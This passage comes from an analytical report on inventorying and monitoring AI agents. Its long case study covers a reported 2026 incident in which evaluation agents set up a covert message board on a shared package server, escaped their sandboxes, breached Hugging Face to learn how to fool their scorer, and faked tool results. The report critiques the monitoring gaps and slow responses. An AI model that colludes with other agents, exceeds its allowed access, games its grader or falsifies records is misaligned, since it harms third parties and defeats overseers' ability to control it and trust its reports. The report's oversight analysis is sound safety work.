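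The IRS provided evidence that none of the 23 had used their access after leaving. An agent running on a schedule would have kept using its access, so the same lapse could do more harm.

### Making access depend on registration

People neglect an inventory if nothing depends on it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggest that the providers of tools and services could refuse agents that lack an identifier. A bank, for instance, might accept payments only from agents with identifiers from certain trusted deployers. The identifier could link to an "agent card" with information about the underlying system, the instance, and the people responsible for it.

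A company can apply the same idea internally by giving credentials, model access and network routes only to registered agents. If the retailer's model gateway refused requests that lacked a registered agent's credential, the invoice script would stop working the next time the employee ran it. The error message could link to the registration form. The firewall on the retailer's servers could open a route to the payment system only for agents registered to issue refunds.

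This arrangement would also have stopped the supplier agent if IT had deleted the agent's entry when the analyst left. The agent would have failed to renew its short-lived key and lost access within minutes.

Registration has to be quick, or people will look for ways to avoid it. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, software observes properties that an agent can't choose, such as where it runs and under which service account, and issues a credential based on them. A person can therefore approve the support agent's definition once, and software can register each instance as it starts.

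China's national system for agent identities involves more work. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) explains that a person proves their identity once, through a service of the Ministry of Public Security, then links each new agent to that identity in a separate, deliberate step. The ministry holds the person's real name and a second body holds the link to the agent, so neither has the whole record. The scheme is voluntary under present law. A sub-agent that shares its parent's tool server also inherits the parent's keys, so a service that checks keys can't tell the parent and any such sub-agents apart.

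*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) reported that no methods existed for determining whether an agent had created a sub-agent. A company that controls the software its agents run on can now record a sub-agent's parent whenever it issues the sub-agent a credential, but it can't do this for a sub-agent that never requests one.

Stolen credentials are another gap. Chan and colleagues distinguish between altering an identifier in transit, forging one, and using a genuine identifier for a different instance. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can prevent the first two. The third is harder to prevent, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) argues that today's credentials make it easy, because agents typically hold secrets that anyone with a copy can use and that give access to far more than one task needs. It proposes keys that never leave the hardware they are stored in and work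 for only one service. If the employee in accounts copied the support agent's key into the invoice script today, the gateway would let the script through under the support agent's name.

An unregistered agent may also avoid the check. It could operate a website through a browser as a person would, or have a registered agent fetch data for it. And the check doesn't cover personal accounts, local models, or agents inside a supplier's software.

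*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an independent legal registry that would tie every agent to an identified owner. The registry would prevent people from running agents under many false identities, but only "within the registered population". A company's own controls have the same limit. They can guarantee a great deal about registered agents and hinder unregistered ones, but they can't show how many unregistered agents exist.

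Strict enforcement can also harm people outside the company. Chan and colleagues warn that if useful services accept only agents from certified deployers, users may have to rely on a few powerful companies that can monitor them closely. In *IDs for AI Systems*, they therefore recommend limited experiments focused on activities such as large payments and contacting people. Agents without an ID would keep some access, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they could make.

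People who run their own agents would need an easy way to obtain identifiers. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Two years later, *Law at the Speed of AI* still finds no widely trusted issuer of agent identifiers. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to fall short and argue for legal mandates.

The retailer could follow the advice to concentrate on important activities by requiring registration for every agent that issues refunds or deletes shared files. A limit on requests would probably be enough for agents that only read stock levels.

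### Testing whether agents are missing

Once the retailer issues credentials only to registered agents, the list of credentials will match the inventory almost perfectly. This doesn't show that the inventory is complete, because the retailer used the inventory to decide which agents got credentials. To check for missing agents, the retailer needs a source that doesn't depend on registration, such as the payment ledger, the model supplier's bill or a scan of employees' computers.

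Oswal and Cadeddu argue that such a comparison is valuable because it shows where the sources disagree. An agent that appears in the company's code but that nobody has ever run is not a problem, but a running program with a valid credential that appears in nobody's code is a serious one, and somebody should investigate it that day.

Comparisons like this are standard advice, but not every organization makes them. In 2025 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) told the IRS to reconcile the assets on a security platform with those in its inventory system. MeriTalk reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency had no documented procedure for checking whether its inventory of IT systems was complete.

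A company can also directly test how well it finds agents by running harmless ones without telling the people who look for them. Suppose the retailer starts 20 test agents that only read a dummy file and send a short request to a model. It puts five on laptops, five in its cloud account, five on an agent-building platform and five inside purchased software. After a month, the security team has found 16.

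With only 20 test agents, a discovery rate of 80% means the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The breakdown by location is more useful. If the team found only one of the five agents in purchased software but all 15 of the others, the retailer knows to search its purchased software next. The test agents should resemble those that employees really make, and each needs an end date and somebody in charge who knows about it, so that the test doesn't leave more untracked agents running.

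The time from an agent's start to its registration is also worth measuring. On average, the number of agents waiting for registration equals the number that start each week times the weeks each one waits. If ten agents start each week and registration takes three weeks, about 30 are missing from the inventory at any time. Cutting the wait to one day would reduce that to between one and two.

The usual calculation of the average wait for registration leaves out agents that nobody ever registers. If half of all agents never reach the inventory and the rest reach it in a day, the company will report an average of one day. It should therefore count any unregistered agents it finds by other means as still waiting, starting from the earliest trace of each. An agent that runs for five minutes will be gone before anybody can register it by hand, so only automatic registration can add it to the inventory.

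Finally, the retailer should check that each listed agent sends data to the monitor. A field that reads "monitored" may only mean that somebody once intended to connect the agent. As with Oswal and Cadeddu's idle verifier, an absence of errors doesn't show that the connection works, so the retailer should look for a record that ought to arrive. It could have each agent perform a harmless test action every day and confirm that the monitor received it, or it could compare totals. If the support agent held 1,990 conversations last week and the monitor received 1,700 runs, about 15% are missing.

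The same check finds entries for agents that no longer exist. An inventory of 500 entries could include 100 of these and omit 100 running agents, and its total would still be right. A company therefore can't establish completeness by comparing totals alone.

### Estimating how many agents nobody has found

Two overlapping lists of agents can be used to estimate how many agents are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same calculation failed to reveal missed misbehaviour in the example of OpenAI's monitor, but it works better when the two lists are independent.

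Suppose a company's inventory lists 400 agents and a search of its network logs finds 300, of which 200 are also in the inventory. The inventory therefore contains two-thirds of the agents that the search found. If the search was equally likely to find listed and unlisted agents, the inventory should also contain about two-thirds of all agents. Since 400 is two-thirds of 600, the estimated total is 600. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the number of agents on both, the formula is:

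N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 300 / 200 = 600

The company has seen 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 distinct agents, so about 100 of the estimated 600 are on neither list. The inventory by itself is missing about 200. Chance alone could move the estimated total by roughly 35 in either direction.

A larger error can come from dependence between the sources. Large, busy agents are more likely to appear in the network logs, and their owners are probably also more likely to register them, which makes the estimate too low. One way to describe the dependence is as an odds ratio, which compares the odds that the search finds a listed agent with the odds that it finds an unlisted one. The two lists in the example are compatible with any of these totals:

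| Odds ratio | Agents on neither list | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 550 |
| 1 (independent) | 100 | 600 |
| 3 | 300 | 800 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The company can't tell from the two lists which row is correct. The odds ratio can also be below one, for instance if the inventory mostly covers cloud accounts and the search mostly covers office laptops. The lists then overlap little, so the formula overestimates the total.

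Errors in matching records can be just as serious. If 40 of the 200 shared agents have different names in the two sources, the company will count only 160 matches. The estimate rises to 400 × 300 / 160 = 750, although the actual number of agents has not changed.

Duplicates have a similar effect, and automated tools can produce many of them. In *DHS and Selected Agencies Need to Address Shortcomings* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how three agencies discovered devices and found that one agency's tools had given two or more identifiers to about 40% of the hardware on its network. If 40% of the agents in the company's network search had two entries each, the search would appear to have found 420 agents instead of 300. With 200 matches, the estimate would be 840.

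Entries for agents that no longer exist also raise the estimate. If 100 of the 400 agents in the inventory are gone and none of them is among the 200 matches, the correct calculation is 300 × 300 / 200 = 450. The company should therefore remove these entries before it compares the lists. It should also take both lists at the same time, because agents that start or stop between two dates reduce the overlap.

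The method estimates only the agents that had some chance of appearing in both sources, however carefully the records are handled. If another 150 agents run on employees' own phones, they appear in neither the inventory nor the network logs, and the estimate remains 600 when the true total is 750.

Test agents can help expose these problems. According to the estimate, the two sources together have found 500 of 600 agents, or 83%. If they find only 10 of 20 realistic test agents, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the company probably has many more than 600 agents. A third source would also help if it relies on a different kind of trace.

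### Experience with device inventories

US federal agencies have already undertaken a large inventory of this kind for devices. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme, which supplies agencies with automated tools that find the hardware and software on their networks. The programme's first phase let agencies compare what they thought they had with what the tools detected.

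CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the department's Kevin Cox as saying that agencies had about 44% more devices on average than they expected, and that some had "several hundred percent" more. Nextgov's *DHS Cyber Monitoring Program Is Shedding Light on Agencies’ Shadow IT* (2019), also citing Cox, reports that agencies found 75% more assets with the automated tools than with manual reporting. If the tools' counts were right, agencies had expected about 69% of their devices and manually reported about 57%.

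These figures come from the official in charge of the programme, and neither article explains how the agencies dealt with duplicates, which matters given what GAO found. A tool that gives two identifiers to 40% of devices would report 140 devices for every 100 real ones, so even an agency with a perfect inventory would seem to have missed many. Duplicates are much less likely to explain an excess of several hundred percent. The figures are decent evidence that manual lists omitted many devices, but they don't reliably measure how many.

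The programme has since made progress, but the task is not complete. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) reports that officials at 22 of 23 large civilian agencies think CDM helps reduce their exposure to attack. The department has carried out all six of GAO's 2020 recommendations to it, including one on unique hardware identifiers. But officials at seven agencies said they still had to correct reports by hand because of poor data. Federal guidance requires agencies to report at least 90% of government-supplied equipment through the programme, so an agency can comply while leaving out up to 10% of that equipment.

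GAO has put the programme's cost at around $10 billion through 2031. Devices are also easier to count than agents, since a laptop usually lasts for years and can't copy itself. Some scepticism is therefore reasonable when a company claims to have a complete list of its agents after a few months of work.

### What "complete" can mean

A company can make a claim of completeness testable by stating what the inventory covers, when, in what unit, and with how much error. The company with two lists could put it like this:

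"As of noon on 1 October 2026, we had identified 500 agents with access to our systems, using data from company laptops and cloud accounts. We estimate the total at 600, or between 565 and 635 allowing for chance. We counted each agent definition once, however many instances it had, and left out agents on personal devices and in suppliers' software. If agents found in one source are more likely to appear in the other, the total could be 800 or more."

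This is less impressive than "we have a complete inventory", but an auditor can check it and a manager can see what to fix.

What the list should count and which agents it should cover depend on how the company will use it. A count of agent definitions may be enough for an annual report. To stop every copy of a faulty agent, staff need a list of running instances that is accurate to the minute, though that list may only need to cover agents that can move money.

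Within a boundary that narrow, the retailer can build a nearly complete list and measure what is missing. Suppose its payment system made 1,200 refunds in September, and the retailer can trace 1,194 of them to a registered instance or a named employee. It can then investigate each of the other six, which are 0.5% of the total. The retailer should also ask a sample of the named employees whether they made the refunds themselves, since some agents use their owners' logins.

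## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI launched the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it didn't have to discover them before it could monitor them. Even so, it took nine days to learn that they were behind the break-in, which began on 11 July. The case is a good test of how far incomplete monitoring explains an oversight failure when an organisation already knows it is running the agents.

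### The course of the incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models can hack. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But the sandboxes shared a server that supplied software packages, and agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

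| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on the server during training runs, and by 26 May reached the internet through it | In late May, a team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server during an ExploitGym evaluation | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
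| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the unauthorised administrator access, rebuilt the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Regained internet access, set up a new board, and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July | Did not notice the break-in |
| 16–17 July | | After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
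| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | Staff linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and announced it publicly the next day |

At Hugging Face, agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

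Detection of the break-in was slow, but a team noticed the forbidden internet access around the time it began. Even so, OpenAI describes no countermeasure until 5 July, 40 days later.

### The agents' message board

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did together. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on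 GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

One agent, stuck on a task it had judged impossible, set up the board and asked for help. As its computing budget ran down, it handed its work to a successor with a larger budget, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). While it was active, the successor sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents read the board, wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical, and left. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part.

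In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the attack was aimed at obtaining test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had needed only hours to work out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for such answers, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

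OpenAI's own software launched the agents, so its job records presumably contained the total number. But according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The figures of 1,200 and 700 come from the later reconstruction. Even someone reading the package server's logs at the time would have found it hard to tell which agent did what, because many agents had used the same login until the rebuild and could write to the new board without logging in.

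An inventory of instances would not have revealed the collaboration either. It can record which agent started which, but these agents had started separately, on separate tasks. Each entry could have been correct while 1,200 of the agents worked together. Staff would have had to examine the traffic on the shared server or read the runs to see the collaboration.

### How complete the reconstruction is

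Wijk and colleagues had to establish whether they had the records of all the agents involved. They first received about 285 runs, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym run that mentioned the main message board, which brought the total they reviewed to about 1,300.

To test the larger set, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the run that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A sample of 100 only just supports this, because even if they had traced all 100, up to about 3% of the board's messages could come from missing agents, by the rule of three. The test also can't find agents that only read the board.

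Agents faked tool results in at least 96 of the runs. The fakes that investigators found were small tests of a way to make a transcript show one command while the agent ran another. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors receive. Both can be true if the logs accurately recorded false results, but a monitor that relied on those results would still have been misled. An independent record of what happened on the server would be harder to fake from inside a run.

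The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the period under review and could redact non-public information from the published version, although the investigators state that no redaction was important to their conclusions except where noted. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. It made mistakes, and its summaries sometimes made the agents' behaviour sound more innocent than it was.

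### Which monitors covered the evaluation

Before the incident, OpenAI used monitors to read the chain of thought in many of its frontier training runs and in "a significant majority" of its internal coding-agent use, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These included the coding-agent monitor it had described in March. None of them ran on the evaluations in this incident, so none covered ExploitGym.

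OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses in its products, such as classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI said in July that this was intentional because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. That is a good reason to remove a classifier that stops an agent from hacking, but not to do without a monitor that reads runs and alerts staff, since such a monitor needn't change the agents' scores.

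During the evaluation, ordinary security tools monitored the servers and the network and raised the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. They detected unusual traffic, a failing server and odd account activity, but could not show what the agents were trying to do.

It is less clear what monitoring, if any, covered the training runs in which the message board first appeared. OpenAI's later review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the runs that produced the main model. OpenAI does not say whether that run was monitored at the time. If it was, either the monitor missed the behaviour or nobody acted on its warnings, and wider coverage would not have helped.

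Finding the board in July probably didn't require reviewing every run. Suppose OpenAI had launched 40,000 agents, so the 1,200 on the board were 3% of them. A random sample of 100 runs would then have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,200. Many of these agents wrote openly in their reasoning about finding the board and the other agents, so a competent reader should have recognised what was happening.

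### Whether production safeguards would have detected it

A heading in the technical report states that safeguards used in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". OpenAI ran the tests behind this claim itself, after the incident. It describes some of them as preliminary and doesn't state how many runs it tested.

OpenAI found that its cyber classifiers would have flagged high-risk answers in the evaluation. This is weak evidence that they could pick out the agents that left their sandboxes. ExploitGym's tasks require attacks, so a classifier meant to catch attacks could also flag an agent that stayed inside its sandbox.

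In another experiment, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in production. This preventive measure could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. Those seven might still have been enough for an attack, since a single agent found and shared the credentials that gave the others their first access.

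OpenAI's test of auto-review, its blocking monitor for Codex, is more relevant. OpenAI ran the monitor on some of the runs involved in the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The company also says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. By then, however, it had used the findings of its investigation to make that monitoring better at recognising such behaviour, so this result has the same weakness as Anthropic's replays of its own incidents.

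No outsider appears to have tested the claim. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. They think the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not check. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings, but did not say whether this claim was among them.

The claim is still plausible because the agents described their plans so openly. But it assumes that an alert would have led someone to stop the evaluation, and the alert on 27 June did not lead anyone to do so.

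### Three failures of oversight

The lack of monitoring explains part of what went wrong. From 8 July, tens of thousands of agents worked without a chain-of-thought monitor, and OpenAI estimates that the later monitor would have given more than a day's warning. An inventory with a field for each agent's monitor connection could have exposed this gap, because the field would have been blank for every ExploitGym agent. But OpenAI already knew it was running the evaluation, so someone would still have had to decide that a blank field was unacceptable.

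Staff also saw several warning signs, but nobody connected them. One team knew about the message board in May, and responders learned of it in June. The leaders of incident response still did not know about it in early July, and they treated the trouble mainly as a security fault in one server. Rebuilding the server erased the board, but OpenAI had trained the main model while the board was in use, and the company believes this training made agents more likely to create another. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

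If an inventory entry for the evaluation had linked to the model version, its training runs and earlier alerts about either, the July responders could have found the signs from May and June in one place. This would have worked only if the team in May had recorded what it saw.

Some of the evidence was outside OpenAI, where its own inventory would not have helped. Hugging Face found the address of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. The companies made the connection only when they compared stolen credentials on 20 July, three days after OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in.

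A third failure was that alerts did not lead staff to stop the agents in time. By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, responders had identified the evaluation and found the message board. An inventory would have added little to what they knew. OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. They may have thought suspicious network activity was normal in a hacking test, which would be an understandable mistake.

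The cyber evaluations stopped after the server failed, but only until 7 July. A stop on 27 June might have ended the same way if staff had again fixed the server without asking how so many separate agents had learned to misuse it.

On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator access to a cluster. A faster monitor would not have shortened this delay, because it came after the alert.

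### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their own work. It also points out that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package server, which OpenAI's staff could hardly have patched in advance.

The combination of conditions was not very surprising, though. There were 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, but it didn't anticipate how those abilities would combine in a test with so many dead ends.

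OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. The technical report says some of the early warnings "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The dates in OpenAI's technical report support this criticism, especially for May and June.

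In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) judges the monitoring inadequate and criticises OpenAI for not publishing the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill that gap, reporting that OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that any other approach would fail. Unclear limits on the task are therefore an unlikely explanation.

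The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Better monitoring could reveal such behaviour, but removing it would mean changing what the training rewards. The article also points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, and the main model was never on the market. A regulator relying on that duty might not hear about a similar incident if there were no outside victim to disclose it.

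### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it aims to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to every workload in which a model has tools. By 26 August, it required this monitoring for all training and evaluations with tools that involved models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of Astra, its next flagship model, it required monitoring whenever the model had tools. These rules would presumably have covered both models in the July incident. They did not yet cover evaluations of weaker models, or every use of GPT-5.6 Sol outside training and evaluation.

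Neither of OpenAI's August accounts gives the share of tool-connected workloads that the monitors covered. Some research had resumed under the new controls, and other work was waiting for further upgrades. The accounts can't show how much of the extension OpenAI had completed by the autumn.

The new rules for responding to alerts address the failure of 27 June more directly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps work as planned, the pause should come within about an hour of the flag. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

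This reverses the burden of proof, since staff now need a reason to let a suspicious evaluation continue. Under these rules, the responders of 27 June should have paused ExploitGym, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and a person or program must first classify an alert as severe. OpenAI gives violating a critical security boundary as an example. A scan of the internal network might not have been classified as severe in June.

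OpenAI is also building tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. These tools would have been useful in July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that ran on the main model's family. Six days later, they found another version of the model still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. This is the failure in the incident that a complete inventory of running instances would most clearly have prevented.
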